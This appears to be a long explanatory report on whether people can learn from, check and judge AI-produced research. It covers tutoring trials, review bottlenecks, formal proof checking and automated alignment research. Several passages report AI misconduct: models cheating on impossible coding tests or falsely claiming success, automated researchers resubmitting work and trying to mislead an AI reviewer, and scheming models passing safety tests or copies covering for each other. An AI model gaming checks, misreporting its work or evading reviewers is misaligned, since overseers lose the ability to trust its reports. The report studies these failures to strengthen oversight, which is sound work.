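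Zyskind built each answer from the system's own yes-or-no judgement, followed by its separate check of what the closest paper left unanswered, instead of letting the system write freely. This raised the share of Astra's answers that plainly described an open question as open from 8% to 95%. Much of that gain is automatic, because the template prints the judgement at the top. But only asking systems to state their judgement first worked far less well, because their later paragraphs still made the question sound partly answered. The AI readers had mixed reactions to the rebuilt answers.

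A reader who checked every claim this way would lose most of the time the summary saved her. She could instead check the claims her decision depends on, plus a few at random. If 30% of a report's claims are overstated, five random checks have about an 83% chance of finding at least one. If only 5% are overstated, the chance is about 23%, so finding none would be weak evidence that the report is accurate. Random checks also won't find papers the system never retrieved. To find those, she needs a second search or a colleague who knows the field.

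## Whether AI tutoring builds lasting skill in researchers and officials

Only a few hundred people work full time on catastrophic AI risks, so colleagues who know the field are scarce. Some supporters of the first view hope that AI tutors could train more of them. The most ambitious version of the proposal is to make regulators, ministers' advisers and newcomers to alignment research competent in weeks.

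An evaluation of this proposal has to separate what people can do with an AI system from what they can still do without it. For much office work only the first matters, since an official who writes better letters with AI help may never need to write one alone. But the proposal is about people who will check AI systems and sometimes overrule them. If a regulator can find the flaw in a safety case only when an AI system points it out, she adds nothing to the AI system's own review.

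### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of practising mathematics at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbooks. Some had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4. Others had a guarded tutor, the same model supplied with the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

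During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam straight afterwards, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, and the guarded-tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI. The safeguards removed most of the harm, but pupils with the guarded tutor did not learn measurably more than those who used a textbook.

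Bastani and colleagues think pupils with the plain chatbot learned less because they used it as a crutch. The message they sent most often was "What is the answer?" The chatbot's mistakes don't seem to be the main reason. It gave the right answer only about half the time, but when it got the logic of a practice problem wrong, pupils did not do significantly worse on the matching exam problem. A more accurate model would be even easier to rely on in this way. Pupils with the plain chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

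Adults who already know how to program can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a software library that none of them had used. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

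The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most to supervise an AI programmer. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. Anthropic's summary of the research describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so general experience evidently didn't protect people who were learning something new.

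In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) also report that people give up sooner after they have had help from AI. That would matter a good deal in alignment research, where a newcomer may spend weeks on a problem before making any progress.

### When learners kept what they gained

Other experiments have had better results, including one with ordinary ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an analytical essay on it. A minister's adviser does something fairly similar when she is given a new subject. Only some of the students could use AI while learning, and none could use it in the tests.

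Students who had access to AI while learning scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others on a test immediately afterwards and 5.1 points higher on a second test a week later. The later gain is modest, equal to about half a question on the ten-question test. They also wrote clearer and more relevant essays that week, without help. Students with the weakest academic records gained least. Those with AI access were also more likely to break the rules during the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could explain up to a third of the immediate gain.

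Most researchers don't wait even a week to test what people have retained. Contractor and Reyes mention only two other experiments that tested retention, one after a day and one after a week, and both found gains.

The most impressive result comes from a Harvard physics course, where Gregory Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a class in which students solve problems together and the lecturer gives feedback. Students with the tutor learned more in less time, according to a summary in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*. An economist's blog post, *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025), reports an advantage of 0.63 standard deviations in the study's original draft, which would move an average student ahead of nearly three-quarters of the class.

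Kestin's tutor was more specialized than an ordinary chatbot. KQED reports that he gave it the activities and feedback notes he used in class, and told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. According to Harvard University (2024), his team made a limited claim for the tutor, recommending it for a student's first serious introduction to difficult material, which would leave class time for advanced problem-solving and group work. A ministry that followed this advice would use AI to teach its staff the basics and have its few experts teach the harder material.

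Two trials kept a person between the AI system and the learner. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Pupils who got a mathematics question wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats the tutor wrote the messages, and in others an AI model drafted them for the tutor to approve or change. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the drafts with almost no changes, and a later review found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts.

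The best test of learning was the first question on the next topic. Pupils got it right 66% of the time after a chat in which AI drafted the tutor's messages, 61% after a chat with a human tutor alone and 56% after a written hint. The difference between AI drafts and a human tutor alone is uncertain, with a plausible range from about 1 point worse to 12 points better with AI drafts. The advantage of AI drafts over written hints is much more certain, but it fell from 28 points when pupils retried the same question to 10 points on the next topic. Each pupil in the tutoring group could get AI drafts in one session and a human tutor alone in the next, so the trial couldn't measure the effect of months with either.

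In Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues' *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), an AI system advised human tutors during their lessons. Pupils whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master the lesson's topic. Among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, the gain was up to 9 points. If the same held in AI safety, such a system might be most useful for helping mediocre mentors teach like good ones. Three of the five tutors the LearnLM team interviewed said they had learned new ways of teaching from the AI drafts.

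### Who does the thinking

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment and the undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's both had an unrestricted chatbot, mostly running on GPT-4o. The programmers learned less with it and the undergraduates learned more, so the software alone can't explain the difference.

Participants' goals may partly explain the difference. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes told the students to study as they would for a college assignment and gave them lottery tickets for correct test answers. The tests also differed. People probably learn to find errors in code mainly by practicing, whereas a good explanation may be enough to prepare them for a multiple-choice question about gene editing.

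How people used the chatbot mattered too. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted the AI users into six groups. Four people simply had the chatbot write the code. They finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Four others repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors, and averaged 24%. Seven asked it conceptual questions but wrote the code themselves, and averaged 65%. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%.

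These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better learners may just ask better questions. The 65% is also slightly below the 67% average among programmers who had no AI, so apart from the two people at the top, careful users mostly just avoided a loss.

Contractor and Reyes similarly found that students who had ChatGPT do the work for them wrote much better essays while they had it, but a week later their essays were no better than those of students who had never had AI. Students who mainly asked for explanations kept most of their gains in test scores, though the difference between the two kinds of user was too uncertain to be conclusive. Contractor and Reyes also describe research by Strömberg and colleagues, who found that AI raised homework scores but lowered exam scores. The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and got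 high marks for it, presumably because AI had done it.

A tutor's designer can make it harder to skip the thinking. The obvious way is to give hints instead of answers, which probably explains much of the difference between Bastani's two chatbots. But the guarded tutor also had the correct solutions, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the hints contributed. Answers aren't always harmful. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), Pardos and Bhandari tested mathematics help that ChatGPT had written in advance, including material based on worked solutions. They report that learners who received it improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who received no help.

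The tutors that worked also commonly asked learners to try a question before getting help. Kestin's tutor encouraged an attempt, and the British pupils got help only after answering a question wrongly. None of these researchers tested this feature separately, so its effect is plausible but unmeasured. Requiring an attempt can also drive people away. Human tutors changed LearnLM's drafts most often because of pacing, as pupils lost patience when it kept asking questions after they had the answer. A busy official would probably have even less patience and would be free to stop using the tutor.

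Spaced recall means testing people from memory on the same material after days, then weeks. Research on learning has long favoured it over a single intensive session. It suits officials well, because they may learn in March how a company tests for scheming and not need that knowledge until November. But none of the trials above varied the spacing, so they can't show how much spacing would improve AI tutoring.

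Better models may add less to learning than these choices do. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier studies, found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT, perhaps because the lessons rarely needed the newer version's abilities. There may also have been too few studies to detect a difference, and the comparison doesn't cover today's models. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to be worse for learning than chatbots, since people who don't have to write a question have less reason to think about the task.

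### How much carries over to officials and safety researchers

None of these trials tested officials or alignment researchers. The evidence about working professionals mostly concerns using AI to do their jobs rather than to train. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical backgrounds could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it. The researchers compared AI to an "exoskeleton". Contractor and Reyes cite a study whose results were consistent with endoscopists losing skill after they began using AI routinely, but also one in which customer-support workers learned from their AI assistant.

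Teachers are perhaps the closest group to officials in this literature, since they have to explain things and make judgements under constant time pressure. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Alp Sungu, a co-author who also worked on the mathematics trial, told FutureEd he suspects the teachers had AI produce lesson plans and homework with very little input of their own. He thinks the materials weren't good enough as a result.

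Researchers have directly compared AI tutors with expert teachers in surgery. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies with 268 participants and found a small advantage for AI in experts' ratings of the learners' skill, but rated the evidence as low-certainty. These learners are future professionals, but still beginners. In the three trials that *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews, all 281 participants were medical students with no surgical experience. They practised on simulated operations, where the software can measure what learners do and immediately tell them how to improve.

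Researchers and officials seem likely to learn less when AI does the thinking for them. School pupils, undergraduates and experienced programmers all have, and there is no obvious reason why a regulator would be different. The effect might be worse for officials. Contractor and Reyes point out that their students spent the same amount of time learning with or without AI, while in ordinary coursework many students use AI to save time. An official with a briefing due that day is under more pressure to save time than an undergraduate in a laboratory study.

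The benefits are less certain to carry over to researchers and officials, because the successful tutors relied on people who already knew the answers. Teachers wrote the solutions and lists of common mistakes for Bastani's guarded tutor. Kestin supplied his own feedback notes. LearnLM received the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception that usually causes it. Its developers say the trial offers limited evidence about subjects that depend on interpretation and argument.

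Experts could write similar material for the settled parts of AI safety. They know how developers train a model, what a given test can detect, and why a clean result on it doesn't rule out scheming. A well-designed tutor could probably teach this to an official who was willing to do the exercises. But nobody can write an answer key for whether a new proposal for aligning a superintelligence is sound. A tutor could still coach a newcomer on that question, but she might become fluent in the field's arguments without getting better at telling which are right. Some chess grandmasters have learned new concepts from a chess program, but chess players can measure their improvement by their results, and there is no comparable measure for judging alignment proposals.

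The trials also involved too little tutoring to support the claim about weeks. Bastani's pupils had six hours of sessions in total, and the programmers and undergraduates had 35 minutes. The British trial lasted seven weeks, but the pupils normally used the platform for one hour a week. A small gain from an hour of tutoring doesn't show that two months of it would make someone competent to judge a safety case.

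### What a trial with officials would measure

A government could test whether AI tutoring builds lasting skill by randomly assigning staff who will soon have to oversee AI companies to one of three courses of equal length. One group would learn from a guarded AI tutor, another from human experts, and the third by reading with an ordinary chatbot available. All of them would take a test beforehand. Afterwards, they would assess safety cases they had never seen, some sound and some with a serious flaw planted by experts. Including sound cases would prevent officials from getting full marks by rejecting everything.

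Officials would each assess some cases with AI and some without it, then do the same with new cases six months later. They would also state their confidence in each judgement. The unaided results after six months matter most, because they would show whether the skill had lasted. Learners' opinions of their own progress are a poor substitute for a test. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students without AI access guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25 percentage points, about five times the real effect.

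The trial would need about 215 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as big as the one in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, or fewer if the researchers used the first test to adjust for what people already knew. The researchers would also have to supervise the unaided tests, because in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot after clearer warnings. Ideally the officials would take the course alongside their normal jobs, since a tutor that works only for people with no other duties would be of little use to a ministry.

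Such a trial would be harder to run with safety researchers. There are so few of them that the participants would mostly have to be applicants to training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. The trial could test them on tasks with right answers, such as finding planted errors in a paper or predicting the results of an unpublished experiment. It would take years to learn whether the trainees go on to have good ideas of their own, and the middle period of the transition might be over by then.

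## When AI produces research faster than people can check it

The comprehension bottleneck is the limit on how fast people can rely on AI-produced research, given the time they need to read, check and understand it. Some flaws may escape reviewers however long they look, but volume is a problem even when a careful reader would find every error. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the quantity of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it.

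Two OpenAI researchers describe this as already happening. Daniel Selsam says he barely looks at raw code anymore. A pseudonymous colleague says people have no real choice but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first one produced. The colleague thinks people were still reading the code themselves about one model generation earlier.

### How much human checking slows the work

Suppose people keep a share h of a project, measured by the time each part took when people did everything, and AI does the rest k times faster. The overall speed-up S is then:

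S = 1 / ((1 − h)/k + h)

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster. Suppose a research project used to last 100 days, and people spent 20 of them checking results and deciding what to do next, so h is 0.2. If AI does the other 80 days' work 50 times faster, that work takes 1.6 days and the whole project takes 21.6 days, which is about 4.6 times faster than before. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 days of human work, so the project can never go more than 5 times faster.

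Doubling the AI's speed to 100 times would raise the overall speedup only from 4.6 to 4.8 times. Halving the human share to 10% would raise it to about 8.5 times. A company in a hurry therefore has much more to gain from cutting human checking than from faster AI. Cutting out people altogether would make the project go 50 times faster.

Staff time limits how many projects can be finished, even when many run at once. If each project needs 20 days of someone's time instead of 100, the same staff can finish at most five times as many.

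The formula treats h as fixed, but it can change. Good tools might help people check faster. But checking could also take longer, because people often learn what to look for by doing the work themselves, as Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggested. A researcher who no longer does the 80 days of work might need more than 20 days to check it.

### What happened at one software company

Programmers met this bottleneck earlier than most. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a twelve-month goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it. The company did not limit its developers' use of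 AI tools.

Because developers started using AI at different times, He and colleagues could compare each developer's output before and after starting, and subtract the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers estimate more cautiously that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. They can't be sure of the exact size of the effect because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools.

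The company also had more developers by the end, so the total number of pull requests more than tripled. The number of people reviewing them grew by only half, which left each reviewer with about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

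The company got around the limit by lowering h, without its reviewers getting faster. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size.

This did no obvious damage. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. He and colleagues warn that these measures would miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. Alignment researchers may lack even these signals, since a flawed test for scheming can look fine until a more capable model gets past it.

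This is one company with generous budgets and many new projects, so its output probably grew more than it would at most companies. The decline in review may be more widespread. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians had less time to adjust. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If a specialist needed a week to check each family, one person would need seven or eight years to check them all, and nobody specializes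 in every field the manuscripts cover. Academic journals would struggle too, since their referees are mostly volunteers with other jobs.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. When a model writes several papers that build on one another, a mistake can spread to all of them before anyone has read the first.

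By late November, about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

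Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check. He warned that mathematicians would take time to accept the results. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that even reading the roughly 40-page list of abstracts was overwhelming.

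The writing is uneven. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI junk that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed him them. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the papers he looked at did better than that at citing other people's work. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. But Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics. These opinions are compatible, because a result can be correct and important even if almost nobody can use it yet.

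### What a formal proof checker guarantees

A Lean user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a language with exact rules. A small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem as written is true given those axioms, unless the program has a bug or the author has slipped in an extra assumption. The reader doesn't have to trust the author, so a proof that passes is as good from a scheming AI system as from anyone else. Very little else that such a system could produce can be relied on in this way.

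A person still has to check that the theorem is the intended one. In Lean, for example, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared to be natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. Someone who forgets this can state and prove a much easier theorem than intended, and Lean will accept the proof. Reading the statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it takes someone who knows the subject.

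OpenAI's most famous result shows how confusing this can become. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and checking it took another 17. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who trusted the paper because of the Lean code would therefore be studying an argument that no computer had checked.

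A formal check also doesn't help anyone understand why a theorem is true, and that can matter for safety. Aguirre hopes for mathematical proofs that a person can always shut an AI system down. Suppose such a proof defines "the system" as only the program running on the company's computers. The theorem could then be true even if nobody could shut down a copy running elsewhere. Someone who understood how the proof worked would be more likely to notice this gap than someone who knew only that it had passed the check.

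Most alignment research can't go through a proof checker at all, because it concerns how trained models behave in experiments.

### Whether people can learn what only AI systems know

People may be able to learn things that AI systems discover and no person yet knows. The most direct test so far used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the line of play it chose from worse lines it had considered, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

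They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and then do better on new ones. This test eliminated nearly 98% of the candidates. They also dropped concepts that human games accounted for as well as AlphaZero's games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then pulled it back. The pawn move created a weakness that made a queen sacrifice worthwhile a few moves later. The grandmaster solving this puzzle had moved the bishop straight to its final square, which is the natural move but makes the sacrifice fail.

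Together, the four chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. These results are encouraging, but the study had only four players and no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from players learning to look for stranger moves in general, though they think players this strong already do that.

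Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a superhuman program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016 and other strong programs followed. Players improved even on the roughly 60% of moves where they played something different from the program's choice, and when they responded to an opponent who had departed from the program's choices, so they were not just memorising the programs' moves.

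The timing of the improvement suggests that trying out moves with an AI program helped Go players learn. An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), compares two periods in the play of Korean professionals. For the first year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, players could see the moves AlphaGo had made but couldn't test other moves against it, and they hardly improved. In October 2017, open-source programs arrived that let them try any move and see the program's reply and the change in the chance of winning. Their play in the first 50 moves then improved markedly. Professionals on military service, who couldn't use the programs, did not improve.

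Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from an AI system's reasoning and not from its actions alone. That may be right, but the open-source programs also gave players unlimited practice on positions they chose, and the comparison with soldiers can't separate these two explanations. Either one is a reason to prefer tools that let researchers ask "what if?" over tools that only deliver results.

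The improvement was also limited and slow. Professionals played no better in moves 51 to 140, perhaps because positions there are too complicated and vary too much from game to game. According to *Computers and chess masters*, research by Choi and colleagues found that the gain in Go took more than a year to reach its full size, and that younger players gained considerably more than older ones. Anyone learning about alignment from an AI system would have to cover many more subjects than the opening of a board game, and would have no program that could reliably score their work.

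### Ways to raise the limit

People could check only a sample of the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors would choose a piece of research at an AI company and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The researchers would have to explain the design, method and main findings without help from AI, but not aspects of a model's inner workings that the whole field doesn't understand. If they failed, they would have to stop that piece of work until they could explain it. If their unit failed repeatedly, it couldn't release anything.

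Nobody seems to have tried this at an AI company. It would take time from auditors who know the field and from the busiest researchers, though the prospect of an audit might make everyone read more carefully. Sampling can readily reveal that a whole team has lost track of its work, but it is likely to miss a single disastrous flaw. If an AI system has sabotaged one of 1,000 pieces of work and auditors examine 20 at random, they have a 2% chance of even picking the sabotaged one. People can also fluently explain a method that doesn't work.

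Formal checking avoids this gap where it applies, because a computer can check every proof. But translating an argument into Lean takes work, and OpenAI had not done this for more than half of its main results. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks the company should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have spared mathematicians much of the reading but delayed results that are probably correct. Journals could adopt the same rule for AI-written proofs, though it would not help with experimental papers.

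Of these options, only AI review can easily grow as fast as the output. AI reviewers can read everything, including experiments and informal arguments, which is presumably why the software company turned to them. But a reviewer built from the same model as the author may have the same blind spots, and two copies of a scheming model might cover for each other. Companies can partly measure these weaknesses by planting flaws and counting how many the reviewer catches. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage its research and checks whether its oversight detects the sabotage. Such tests only measure how well a reviewer finds the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

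AI systems could also write research that people can follow more quickly. A paper might begin with the main idea, list the earlier results it depends on, and mark the step most likely to be wrong. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI has promised better citations and clearer exposition in future releases. People edited the text of one of OpenAI's October results, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it readable, but such editing uses expert time that is already scarce.

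A developer could instead train models to write clearly by rewarding them when readers say they understand. But readers can feel they understand an argument that is wrong, so this training might produce the persuasive slop that Wentworth fears. It would be safer to reward a model when its readers find errors planted in the paper or correctly predict the result of the next experiment.

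## Whether people can judge alignment research done by AI

More reading time and clearer papers help only if people can recognise a flaw when they look for it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that people can do this for much of alignment research. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that a company could extensively check the research done by its AI systems, conclude that its next model was safe, and be catastrophically wrong, even if none of those systems was scheming.

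### What people would have to judge

The argument concerns plans in which each generation of AI helps show that the next one can be trusted. Before a company puts a new model to work, it needs an overall safety assessment, which combines all the evidence into an estimate of the probability that the model isn't scheming. The estimated risk must be low, and the estimate must be well calibrated. If the new model will do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people could judge that research well enough to assess the model after it.

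Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Others are fuzzy, meaning they lack such criteria, but are still easy to supervise. For example, few people could define exactly what makes something look like a bus, but people rarely misidentify one in a photograph. The institute's researchers worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

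Deciding what an experiment shows about alignment is often such a task. A company can't safely give a model the chance to cause a disaster, so researchers study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or weaker models they have trained to misbehave. They then have to judge how much they can learn about the new model from the results. Combining many results into one assessment is another such task, because the results could all be wrong for the same reason.

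Scientists often make errors of judgement, and later experiments usually correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity forced them to give up the idea. In alignment, people might not discover that an assessment was overconfident until a scheming model acts on its aim after the company has deployed it. This problem is much less serious for a failure like sycophancy, which users can notice and a company can try to fix in the next version.

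### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Alignment research done by humans also contains undetected errors, but the institute's researchers give five reasons to think that errors in research done by AI will be harder to find.

Training that rewards human approval pushes AI systems towards slop, because it leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss. People also write to please reviewers, but training shapes an AI system's work towards approval more strongly.

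AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an automated researcher might put a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. The error is easy to fix, but a reviewer might never think to look for it.

Copies of one model are more likely than a group of people to share a blind spot. They can also produce so many studies that people struggle to notice how the studies depend on each other. A method for aligning a superintelligence might also rely on concepts that people can't understand at all.

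The evidence for these reasons is uneven. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. These results show that models can misreport their work under pressure, but not that careful reviewers would be fooled. The institute's researchers say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. They base their prediction that this will change mostly on how training works.

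### When all the evidence fails together

Suppose an AI system writes ten papers that each give some evidence that its successor isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how AI models behave, and the theory is wrong, all of the evidence could be invalid, even if each paper is reasonable work on its own.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that a scheming model would pass each of five tests with probability 0.2. If the tests are independent, it passes all five with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that one flaw blinds all five, perhaps because the model can tell when researchers are testing it. The probability that the tests miss the schemer is then:

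0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0503

This is about 5%, more than 150 times higher. Five more tests with the same weakness would leave it at about 5%, but one test without that weakness, which a schemer would also pass with probability 0.2, would reduce it to about 1%.

The overall safety assessment changes just as much. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model was scheming, and who knew that a safe model would always pass, should lower that to about 1 in 28,000 after the model passes five independent tests. If the tests might share a flaw, she should lower it only to about 1 in 180.

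In practice, nobody knows the 5%. Reviewers can see that two papers used the same technique but may not know that both relied on an unstated assumption. An AI system could pick a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust its choice. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), David Africa, then at the institute, reports Carlsmith's view that people could check a safety case reasonably well if it rested on independent lines of evidence. Africa adds that some people suspect this works only if aligning a superintelligence requires no argument beyond human understanding.

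### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks people can judge much alignment research about as well as they judge other science. He divides research by how people can check it.

In what he calls "number-go-up" research, people try to improve a measurable score, such as how often a model resists a harmful request. Empirical research, or "normal science", also requires people to interpret experiments, but they can test an interpretation by making new predictions. He includes mathematics in this category because there are strong methods for checking it. People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples include philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it wouldn't count as conceptual research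 because other physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

Carlsmith suggests using automated empirical researchers to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, they could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reach those results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and look for methods that help people find mistakes they had missed.

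He would also study the AI system itself, since people often trust work partly because they know who did it. Researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and see whether it stayed reliable on harder ones that they could still check. If it did, they would have some evidence that it was also reliable on problems too hard for them to check, though the institute's researchers point out that nobody can confirm this directly. A model that learns to predict the results of honesty tests might also become good at designing them, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, it will have learned to predict something else.

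Carlsmith agrees that putting the evidence together into a safety case is partly conceptual. He hopes that people can do enough of this work themselves to reach an alignment MVP. If he is right, AI could take over most of the experiments soon, while people would keep the judgement that is hardest to check. Africa similarly expects AI to be slow to take over turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which research matters. In March 2026 he guessed that AI might make people about twice as good at the first of these, with no dramatic change for at least 18 months.

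### What automated researchers have managed so far

Chen and colleagues' automated researchers tried to improve benchmark scores, so nobody had to judge their 1,601 training methods by reading them.

The automated researchers beat 28 human researchers, but their advantages make the result less impressive. The humans proposed ideas for only seven of the ten failures and couldn't see a score and try again, while each automated researcher could keep revising for up to 48 hours. The winning score for each failure was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. Still, the automated researchers overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, which suggests they would be useful to any team that already had a good set of tests.

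Monitoring caught some of them cheating, in 39 cases, or 2.4% of the total. Most involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight included an attempt to mislead the AI reviewer that approved methods. None of these produced a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases of cheating, so it could have missed some for the reason the institute gives. Chen and colleagues also warn that their approach has no target when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark.

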